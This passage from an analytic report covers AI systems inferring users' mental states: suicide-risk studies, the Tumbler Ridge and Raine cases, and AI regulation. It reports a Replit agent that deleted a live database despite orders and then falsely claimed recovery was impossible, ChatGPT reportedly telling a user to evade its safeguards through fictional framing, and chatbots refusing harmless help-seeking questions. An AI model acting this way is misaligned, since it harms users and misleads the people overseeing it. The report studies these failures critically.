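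The models in this study classified statements in other people's conversations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* that a reconstructed conversation differs from a real exchange in several ways, including whether the model's own earlier replies are present. A chatbot that has agreed with a user for 200 turns might interpret her next message differently from one that reads a transcript.

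Models can also confuse suicidal language with other distress. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* used text teenagers typed on their own phones. In preliminary trials, GPT-4o mini did not separate suicidal language well from signs of depression or anxiety, so the researchers added eight labelled examples to the prompt. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, which based its vignettes on people's own experiences, found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet had more difficulty with suicidality than with partner violence or substance misuse.

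### Rating how serious the risk is

Once a clinician suspects a risk, she has to decide how quickly to act. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave 15 chatbots 112 invented psychiatric cases, of which suicide risk was only one kind. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases to fit one of four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked them all. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them. Averaged over the chatbots, the results were:

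| When the person should get an assessment | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care is enough | 46% | 54% | |
| Within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediately | 94% | | 6% |

The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours each time. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because every chatbot was given the same cases. The explanations often noted that the person was getting much worse or could no longer keep themselves safe, but gave the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence as a reason not to treat the case as an emergency. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, as they did in nearly all their answers, so a clinician could not have used their stated confidence to find the mistakes.

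Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the other cases more. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases similarly and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. A simple correction for each chatbot made its answers more accurate without causing more missed emergencies. However, the researchers tested the correction on reworded messages about the same cases, so it might not work as well on new patients.

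Some of the errors at the middle levels may be due to ambiguity in the cases. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. They agreed less on the two middle levels than on the extremes. For cases that at least 75% of clinicians considered emergencies, the chatbots' miss rate was 8.1%, somewhat higher than the main result.

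The test was easier than a real conversation because each message contained every fact needed for the decision. The typical message was 564 words long. A real person in crisis might write one line, and the chatbot would have to detect that facts were missing and ask for them.

Thomas and colleagues used real conversations, from 100 girls and young women who had contacted krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to the age of 25. Four specialist counsellors rated each history on the nurses' scale. The sample contained 25 people at each of four risk levels. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is now very old. The following results are from runs with no randomness:

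| Risk level | Cases found, with examples in the prompt | Other cases correctly excluded, with examples | Cases found, without examples | Other cases correctly excluded, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 92% | 93% | 49% |
| Moderate | 42% | 67% | 25% | 63% |
| High | 48% | 70% | 5% | 93% |
| Very high | 31% | 92% | 6% | 100% |

The most serious figure is the 49% in the first row. Without examples in the prompt, the model put about half of the people at moderate risk or above in the low-risk group. With a few examples, this fell to 8%. The miss rates for the very high level are higher, but they include people whom the model rated "high", a rating that a counsellor would still take seriously.

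For each question, the software also gave the model only the five most relevant excerpts from the history, while the typical person at very high risk had sent 370 messages. Some of the model's reasoning was inconsistent. In one case, it noted that the patient had confirmed a plan for suicide, then concluded that she had expressed no current suicidal ideation. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but finding out how many would require a new test on real transcripts.

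The best-known study of intermediate risk tested which questions about suicide chatbots would answer, rather than how they judged people. In October 2024, Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 times each, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Clinicians had rated how likely someone was to use each answer to attempt suicide. All three chatbots refused to answer very-high-risk questions directly, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk ones. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* reports that the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. It was also reluctant to answer some harmless questions, such as where someone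 with suicidal thoughts could find help online.

It is hard to tell from a question alone whether the person asking is a student, a worried parent or someone in danger. McBain's results therefore show which information the chatbots gave out, and only indirectly whether they could recognise a person at risk. But studies that described people to chatbots found a similar weakness. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, describes a study of veterans in which three older chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, however acute the case.

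### Responding well

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues found that a chatbot can notice a suicide risk and still respond badly. They were testing VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of chatbots' safety. They had language models play 10 invented users, some at risk of suicide and some not, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI system.

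Clinicians recorded a failure to flag a risk in only 4 of their 270 ratings on detection. But in 144 of their 270 ratings on asking about the risk (53%), they recorded a potentially harmful failure to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. This resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, since the chatbots nearly always flagged a possible risk but often did not ask the questions needed to judge how serious it was.

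VERA-MH uses a language model as the judge so that developers can test new chatbots without clinicians. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, while the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better judge than a clinician, because a majority view is more stable than one person's opinion. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, so it agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would. More worryingly, the four models they tried as judges caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially harmful.

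The scoring rules also rate a chatbot that fails to recognise a risk as having "high potential for harm", but one that sees a risk where there is none as "suboptimal". This ranking is sensible for a chatbot that will next ask a question or suggest a helpline, but not for a system that could have someone detained.

Clinicians typically rated the invented users' way of communicating 3 out of 5 for realism. Their assessment of a user's suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and when it differed, it was usually lower. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the evaluation, so clinicians from elsewhere should repeat the ratings.

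Responses may also get worse as a person reveals more. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 clinicians and trainees play fictional clients who disclosed one risk factor in each message. They rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model. The more risk factors a client had disclosed, the less likely the model was to invite further conversation. Research that Judd and colleagues cite found that asking people about suicide does not give them suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, so holding back may not be the safer choice. A person who has just taken the risk of telling someone may also feel dismissed. The study tested one model and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors, so it is unclear how common this pattern is.

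### Agreement with experts and what happened next

Most of these studies did not use the words of people who were at risk, and all of them compared the models with expert opinion:

| Study | Who wrote or spoke the words | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kalinich and colleagues | Test statements placed in real and synthetic conversations | Clinicians' view of each statement |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Language models | The urgency intended for the case, and clinicians' ratings |
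| Thomas and colleagues | Young people using a crisis service | The majority view of four counsellors |
| McBain and colleagues | Researchers | Clinicians' ratings of the questions |
| Bentley and colleagues | Language models | Clinicians' ratings of the chatbots' behaviour |
| Judd and colleagues | Clinicians playing clients | Guidelines, as those clinicians applied them |

None of these studies recorded whether anyone later attempted suicide. Since clinicians predict attempts poorly, a model that agreed with them perfectly would share their mistakes. Agreement is more meaningful for detection than for severity. A trained reader can usually tell whether a statement expresses a wish to die, but experts disagree among themselves about severity, and judging it means predicting what will happen.

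Clinicians and models can also make different mistakes. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians watched three simulated psychiatric interviews, while 10 models read the transcripts. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that an expert panel did not, while the models more often answered that they could not assess a symptom. Some of these answers were reasonable because the models could not see the patient, but the models also gave them more often than the clinicians did for symptoms that could be assessed from the text.

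A better study would compare models' ratings with later suicide attempts recorded in health records, as researchers have done with clinicians' assessments. This is difficult because a good service acts on its ratings, so a person's survival doesn't mean that a high rating was wrong. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by having models rate old transcripts that no model had influenced, although the counsellors' actions would still have affected the outcomes.

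### What an unconscious patient would choose

The life-support example in the section on irreversible errors assumed that a model could infer a patient's wishes with 80% probability. Today, relatives usually have to make this inference, and in many places they are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. Few people have written their wishes down in advance, and written instructions often don't cover the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes.

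*Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review which found that relatives wrongly predict patients' wishes in around a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that relatives do no better than chance. If chance means a coin toss, these claims conflict, because relatives in the review were right about two thirds of the time. But if two thirds of patients would want a treatment, a stranger who always answered yes would be right just as often, so relatives may add less than their accuracy suggests.

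In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys of many people about hypothetical treatments to predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that the method treats the patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the alternative they proposed in 2024, a personalised predictor they call the P4. Developers would further train an existing language model on material by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and interviews. When that person could no longer decide, doctors and relatives could describe the treatment options to the model and ask what the person would have chosen. The model's output could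 also include reasons. In one example, the output refers to an email that a man called John wrote to Jack, whose father could not communicate after a stroke. John said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Earp and colleagues want relatives and doctors to weigh the prediction with other evidence rather than simply follow it.

Nobody has yet shown that the P4 works. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed a detailed prototype. The closest study is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and conventional machine learning to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Starke and Jox, two early critics of the P4, helped to develop its three models. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners.

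That improves on the partners' predictions, but it still means about 29 mistakes per 100 people. The two kinds of mistake are not equally reversible. If doctors resuscitate someone who did not want it, that person may be able to refuse further treatment later, though they may have suffered a great deal. In the life-support example, ending treatment was worth considering only if the inference was at least 75% likely to be right, so a typical prediction from this system would not be enough.

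Results for language models that imitate individuals are mixed. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. But in one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models built to imitate particular people predicted less than 60% of their choices. Neither result concerns life-and-death treatment.

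Testing the P4 on the patients it is meant for is even harder. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reports that Ahmad, a researcher at Harborview, an American hospital, is planning models that would predict patients' wishes correctly about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives already do. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and is able to say whether it was right, so the results would exclude cases in which a mistake led to death. Earp and colleagues suggest asking healthy people about hypothetical illnesses and questioning patients shortly before they lose the ability to decide. Both suggestions are sensible, but a healthy person imagining a coma may not want what she would want if she were in one.

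### Objections to a personalised predictor

People present themselves selectively online, and what they write to amuse friends may not be what they believe. Someone who posts "just shoot me if I ever end up like that" after visiting a care home has not refused treatment. Earp and colleagues reply that developers could leave out social media, that some people express themselves more honestly online, and that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their wishes with a doctor or family. The last point is fair, but a doctor can ask what the patient meant, while a P4 would have to separate jokes from wishes in old messages whose author can no longer explain them.

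A related worry is that the model might default to what most people in its original training text would want. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that testing can settle. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks the problem is deeper. If the patient's writings contain good evidence of her wishes, relatives can read it themselves in context; otherwise, the model can only produce something that sounds like her.

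John's email illustrates Marchegiani's first case. His family would learn more from the email than from a model's summary of it, and they could check that it exists. In an intermediate case, thousands of messages might contain many weak hints that together point one way, though no single message is decisive. A P4 would be most useful for such a patient, but its prediction would also be hardest for her family to check.

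Emails and private messages are intimate, and a patient who cannot decide about treatment cannot give permission to use them either. Earp and colleagues would prefer that people choose in advance what a P4 may use. Otherwise, a relative could consent on the patient's behalf, or developers could use only public material, which would probably make the P4 less accurate. Running the model on a local computer would keep the data from outside companies but not from the patient's family, who might be the people she least wanted to read her messages. The people she corresponded with have not consented either.

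*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but those of about 30% changed unpredictably. Doctors who relied on even a perfect record of past wishes would therefore be wrong about some patients. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on old memories, and that a P4 could include material from recent weeks, whereas a written directive may be many years old. This is a good reply to the objection that relatives or directives are more up to date, but it does not help with wishes that changed after the last message, or that would have changed because of the illness itself.

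Critics also disagree with Earp and colleagues about how accurate the P4 must be. Earp and colleagues think it could be useful even if it only matched relatives' accuracy, because it might relieve relatives of some of the burden and would help patients who have nobody. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, whom they quote, want it to be demonstrably more accurate than relatives if doctors use it to question what relatives say or settle disputes among them. Both can be right, since using a prediction to overrule a relative requires more support than offering it for the relative to consider.

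Ballantyne and Style suggest using a P4 to draft a person's advance directive while she can still make decisions. This would avoid much of the difficulty, because she could find and correct the model's mistakes about her wishes before anyone acted on them, though her wishes might still change later.

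## What deployed systems have done with inferences about their users

In June 2025, OpenAI faced a decision much like the one about the man outside his brother's house. Its staff had to decide what to do about a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. They closed the account but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

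### From the flag to the killings

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous users. Automated tools scan what people write and do. When the tools flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a longer investigation. OpenAI says it needs these reviewers because software may detect worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

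O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but did not refer her, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

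The people suing OpenAI give a different account of that debate. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports their allegation that investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. No court has tested these claims. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denies that public relations played any part.

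Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the authorities released her name. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

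| Step | Software or people | What OpenAI has confirmed | What is alleged or not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software | An automated system detected the account | Which tool it was and how confident; one lawsuit says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Review | People | She had violated the usage policy | Whether the investigators recommended telling the police |
| Ban without a referral | People | The case did not meet the threshold | Who made the final decision |
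| Second account | Software | The system for repeat violators did not catch it in time | How much of the violent material came from this account |

Nothing made public so far shows that a model misread Van Rootselaar. Software flagged her, from among hundreds of millions of users, for breaking OpenAI's rules on violence, and people decided not to call the police. Such a flag is not a prediction that the user will kill someone. It also isn't clear that a language model flagged her, because OpenAI's tools include simpler ones such as blocklists.

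### How the threshold changed

O'Leary also wrote in her letter that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who pose an imminent risk but never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement".

The company now requires less evidence before it acts, so the same conversations would lead to a different decision even if its software understands users no better than before. The old criteria made some sense, because someone who has chosen a victim, a weapon and a day is more likely to be serious than someone who is only furious. But a chatbot has only what the user chooses to type, and a person who has worked out all the details may have no reason to mention them, so their absence is weak evidence that there is no plan.

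The statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is hard to weigh because everyone who contributed to it knew what Van Rootselaar had done. A better test would be to mix her 2025 conversations with those of other banned users, remove the names, and ask reviewers unfamiliar with the case which users they would report. This would also show how many other people OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria. That number matters just as much, and OpenAI has not published it.

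After deciding in June 2025 not to report her, OpenAI kept enough information to reverse that decision at any time in the next eight months. According to O'Leary, the company began revising its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter. She does not mention anyone going back over accounts that reviewers had banned under the old threshold, and without such a review, the option to report later has no value.

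The ban may have made this harder. It stopped the company from learning anything more through the account it was watching, and she continued on another account that the company had not connected to her. This was a drawback of what looks like a moderate step between doing nothing and calling the police. A question from a trained person might have revealed something about what she intended, but it might also have warned her to be more careful.

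### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and thirty other people who had been at the school sued in September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the government of British Columbia then filed its own suit, arguing that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

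OpenAI denies that the law required it to warn the police before a school shooting. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the claims some weeks before a less redacted version of its filing became public on 7 December. In the filing, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

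That duty comes from a killing in California in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this can mean warning the person, telling the police or taking other steps.

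Unlike a therapist, OpenAI does not treat its users, and no one at the company has read what most of them wrote. The difference is smaller for the few accounts that trained investigators have examined, and the plaintiffs rely mostly on those accounts. If a court applied the words "should have concluded" to chatbots, a company could be liable for failing to notice a danger, as well as for keeping quiet about one it had noticed. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

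The Tarasoff case also gives reason to doubt that one call to the police is enough, since the psychologist called them and Tarasoff was still killed. A call to the RCMP might have prevented the attack in Tumbler Ridge, but nobody can say how likely that was without knowing what officers would have found and what they could lawfully have done.

The plaintiffs also object to ChatGPT's replies. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and advised her to get around its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

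Both accounts could be true. A system that refuses 1,800 requests has clearly detected that something is wrong, but that total means little unless we also know how many dangerous requests it answered. OpenAI adds that after a series of cautious replies in autumn 2025, she complained about the new version and said she would use another company's AI. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is right, the stricter replies limited the help ChatGPT could give her but may not have changed her aims much.

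On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the conversations sealed, though the parties still have to agree on how to handle the complete logs. Until outsiders can read more of the logs, it is difficult to judge how clear the user's intentions were in June 2025.

### Suicidal users and the Raine case

OpenAI finds signs of possible suicidal intent far more often than it reports anyone for planning violence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

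These estimates come from flagged chats, not clinical assessments, as jitendra.co's *ChatGPT users flags signs of psychosis* points out. Because the share is so small, wrongly counting even one in a thousand of the other users would add about 800,000 people, two thirds of the total. OpenAI also warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures a lot. The estimate still indicates the scale of the problem. Even if it is several times too high, a company would need a very large staff of clinicians to read every such conversation as it happens.

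OpenAI treats users who may harm themselves differently from those who threaten others. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, it does not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy. ChatGPT instead suggests helplines and other support, and in rare cases OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their account to their teenager's.

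ChatGPT's parental alerts may be very rare. Common Sense Media tried 450 prompts on teen safety and triggered only two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. The result can be treated as a detection rate only if every prompt should have triggered an alert.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the conversations continued. If so, the software repeatedly detected the danger, but no adequate response followed. The complaint also says that the software scored a photograph he sent on the day he died at 0% for self-harm risk, which would be a failure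 of detection.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's death by suicide. In its reply, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had misused the product.

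ChatGPT's hundred suggestions of help are evidence that it detected the risk at least some of the time. They are weaker evidence that it responded well, because repeating a suggestion that has failed many times is unlikely to work. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, which is consistent with what Kalinich and colleagues later found when they tested detection. In Tumbler Ridge, a flag led people to read the account and make a decision, but the Raine family alleges that hundreds of flags in their case led to no such review.

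### Arrests and disputed alarms

There are also several cases in which a company's report led to an arrest and the person's intentions are uncertain.

The case with the most evidence of a plan is from Florida. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went, described waiting for her in a gym car park, and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI told the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His messages contained a target, means and timing, so they would probably have met even the old threshold. But his lawyer says he owned no guns. People can invent the details that make a plan look credible, and his guilty plea does not show whether he would have carried out the killing.

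In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. He had allegedly discussed this with ChatGPT for two months. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to the Brazilian authorities. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If this is accurate, the objection is serious, because the same sentence could be part of a plan, an answer to a leading question or a line in a story ChatGPT had helped write. OpenAI nevertheless linked to a report of this case as an example of its referrals making a difference.

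Another Florida case involved Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a 30-year-old woman wrote to it early one morning in September 2026 that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right then. About 20 hours later she wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, people reviewed them, and the police arrested her on a charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. She told officers that she used Claude like a diary. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

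Her explanation is better evidence of who she thought would read the messages than of whether she meant them, since people put real plans in diaries as well as fantasies. She went 20 hours without carrying out the first threat, which suggests that it was an outburst, but her remark about the gun suggests something worse. The reviewers could reasonably have been alarmed, and she may still never have intended to hurt anyone, so the alarm is contested but not proven false.

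The arrest of the girl in Tennessee over a joke is a much clearer mistake. School monitoring also has figures that the chatbot cases lack. In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring program Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to records obtained by the Associated Press. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be no cause for concern, including over 200 that came from homework. Most of these probably did little harm, because they were alerts for staff to check. The figure can't be applied to OpenAI's referrals, which go through human review first, but it gives some idea of how much harmless material reviewers may have to read.

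That reading has drawbacks of its own. In 2025, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reported OpenAI's statement that it sends the conversations of users who intend to harm others to a small team of reviewers. To be useful, the team must also read some conversations whose authors had no such intention. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, and users can appeal against a ban. A successful appeal restores the account, but it can't make a reviewer forget what the user wrote about her marriage or illness. People who know about the review may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who would have accepted its suggestion to get help.

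### What the cases cannot tell us about frequency

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is at most about one for every four million weekly users, if ChatGPT had at least as many users as a year earlier. The company says the referrals are disrupting violent plots. But both Rijo and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) observe that it has not said how many led to an arrest, how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless, or how the total compares with any earlier quarter.

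The public cases cannot fill this gap, because missed threats become public more often than false alarms do. Calculating the false-alarm rate also requires counting the users whom reviewers correctly left alone, and the public does not hear about them.

A single well-documented case can establish that a certain failure happens, and how. The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a company can detect a dangerous user and not report her, and that a banned user can return unnoticed. Designers of similar systems should plan for both failures, even if they are rare. But the case can't show that reporting more people would do more good than harm, because that depends on how many others with similar conversations never hurt anyone.

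OpenAI could publish much of what is missing. It already counts the emergency requests for user data that it receives from governments. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it received 28 in the first half of 2026, and 10 in the previous six months, when it disclosed data in one case. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including the outcomes of referrals. The most useful figures would be the number of accounts flagged, reviewed and referred, and what the police concluded about a random sample of the people referred. To estimate how many dangerous users it misses, the company would have to start with people known to have attacked someone, and check how many had accounts and how its systems had assessed those accounts.

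### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin had stated his wishes plainly, so the agent did not have to infer them, but it failed to act on them. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible human excuse whatever caused its behaviour.

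The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but he tried the rollback function and it worked. The deletion was reversible because a stored copy existed and the agent had not destroyed it, although deleting a database is often treated as a typical irreversible act. The same command would have permanently destroyed the data on a system with no backups. Even a backup can't recall an email the agent has sent or recover entries made since the last copy.

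The false statement about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt everything by hand or let the copy expire. People therefore need a way to check what they can undo without relying on the system that made the mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate the databases its agent uses in development from live ones. An agent that ignored its user's wishes while developing an application could then destroy much less.

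## Laws, company rules and technical safeguards

Replit's plan to separate its databases would make the same mistake less harmful, but would not make its agent better at following a user's wishes. Some rules about inferred mental states also limit what anyone may do because of a poor inference, while others stop people from relying on poor inferences at all.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *Prohibited AI practices*, contains two relevant bans. The first covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The second covers systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits.

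The ban on inferring emotions applies only to biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing, according to European Commission guidelines from February 2025. If software in a European school inferred from a pupil's voice that she was furious and about to become violent, the school could use it only under one of the exceptions. If the software inferred the same thing from her written messages, as in the Tennessee case, this ban would not apply. Lawmakers justified the ban partly by noting that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and written jokes vary in the same way.

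The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Commission's example of a forbidden system is one that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The man's threat and his message from outside his brother's house are evidence of what he has done, so a system that relied on them would probably be legal. Private companies mostly fall outside the ban, unless they act for the police or a law requires them to assess the risk of particular crimes.

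The Act allows other systems but classes them as high-risk. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives the example of a system that uses the sentiment and pattern of people's online posts to flag possible extremists. The Commission's *Biometrics* gives another example, police body cameras that infer anger from posture and movement to predict a fight.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities. Article 14 has no such rule for inferred intentions, which are harder to confirm than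 someone's identity.

These provisions apply from different dates, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on inferring emotions at work or school and on predicting crime from profiling alone | In force since 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight and other requirements for high-risk uses such as policing | 2 December 2027 |
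| The same requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The two later dates reflect the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. About a year after the bans began to apply, no regulator had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Most of these rules may not apply to a chatbot company that screens its own users' messages. The rules on emotion recognition don't apply because the screening system reads text, and the high-risk category for predicting crime covers systems intended for use by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf.

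### AI therapy in American states

Illinois goes further than the EU in one respect. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", whether from a face or from text. They also may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

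The ban applies however accurate the model is. Most of the proprietary models that Kalinich and colleagues tested did better than clinicians at recognising suicidal statements. An Illinois therapist who used one as a second reader of session transcripts would apparently break the law, even if the client had agreed. The ban prevents false alarms from the model, but it also prevents the model from catching something the therapist missed. The law does not cover everyone who might make such inferences. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, and it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

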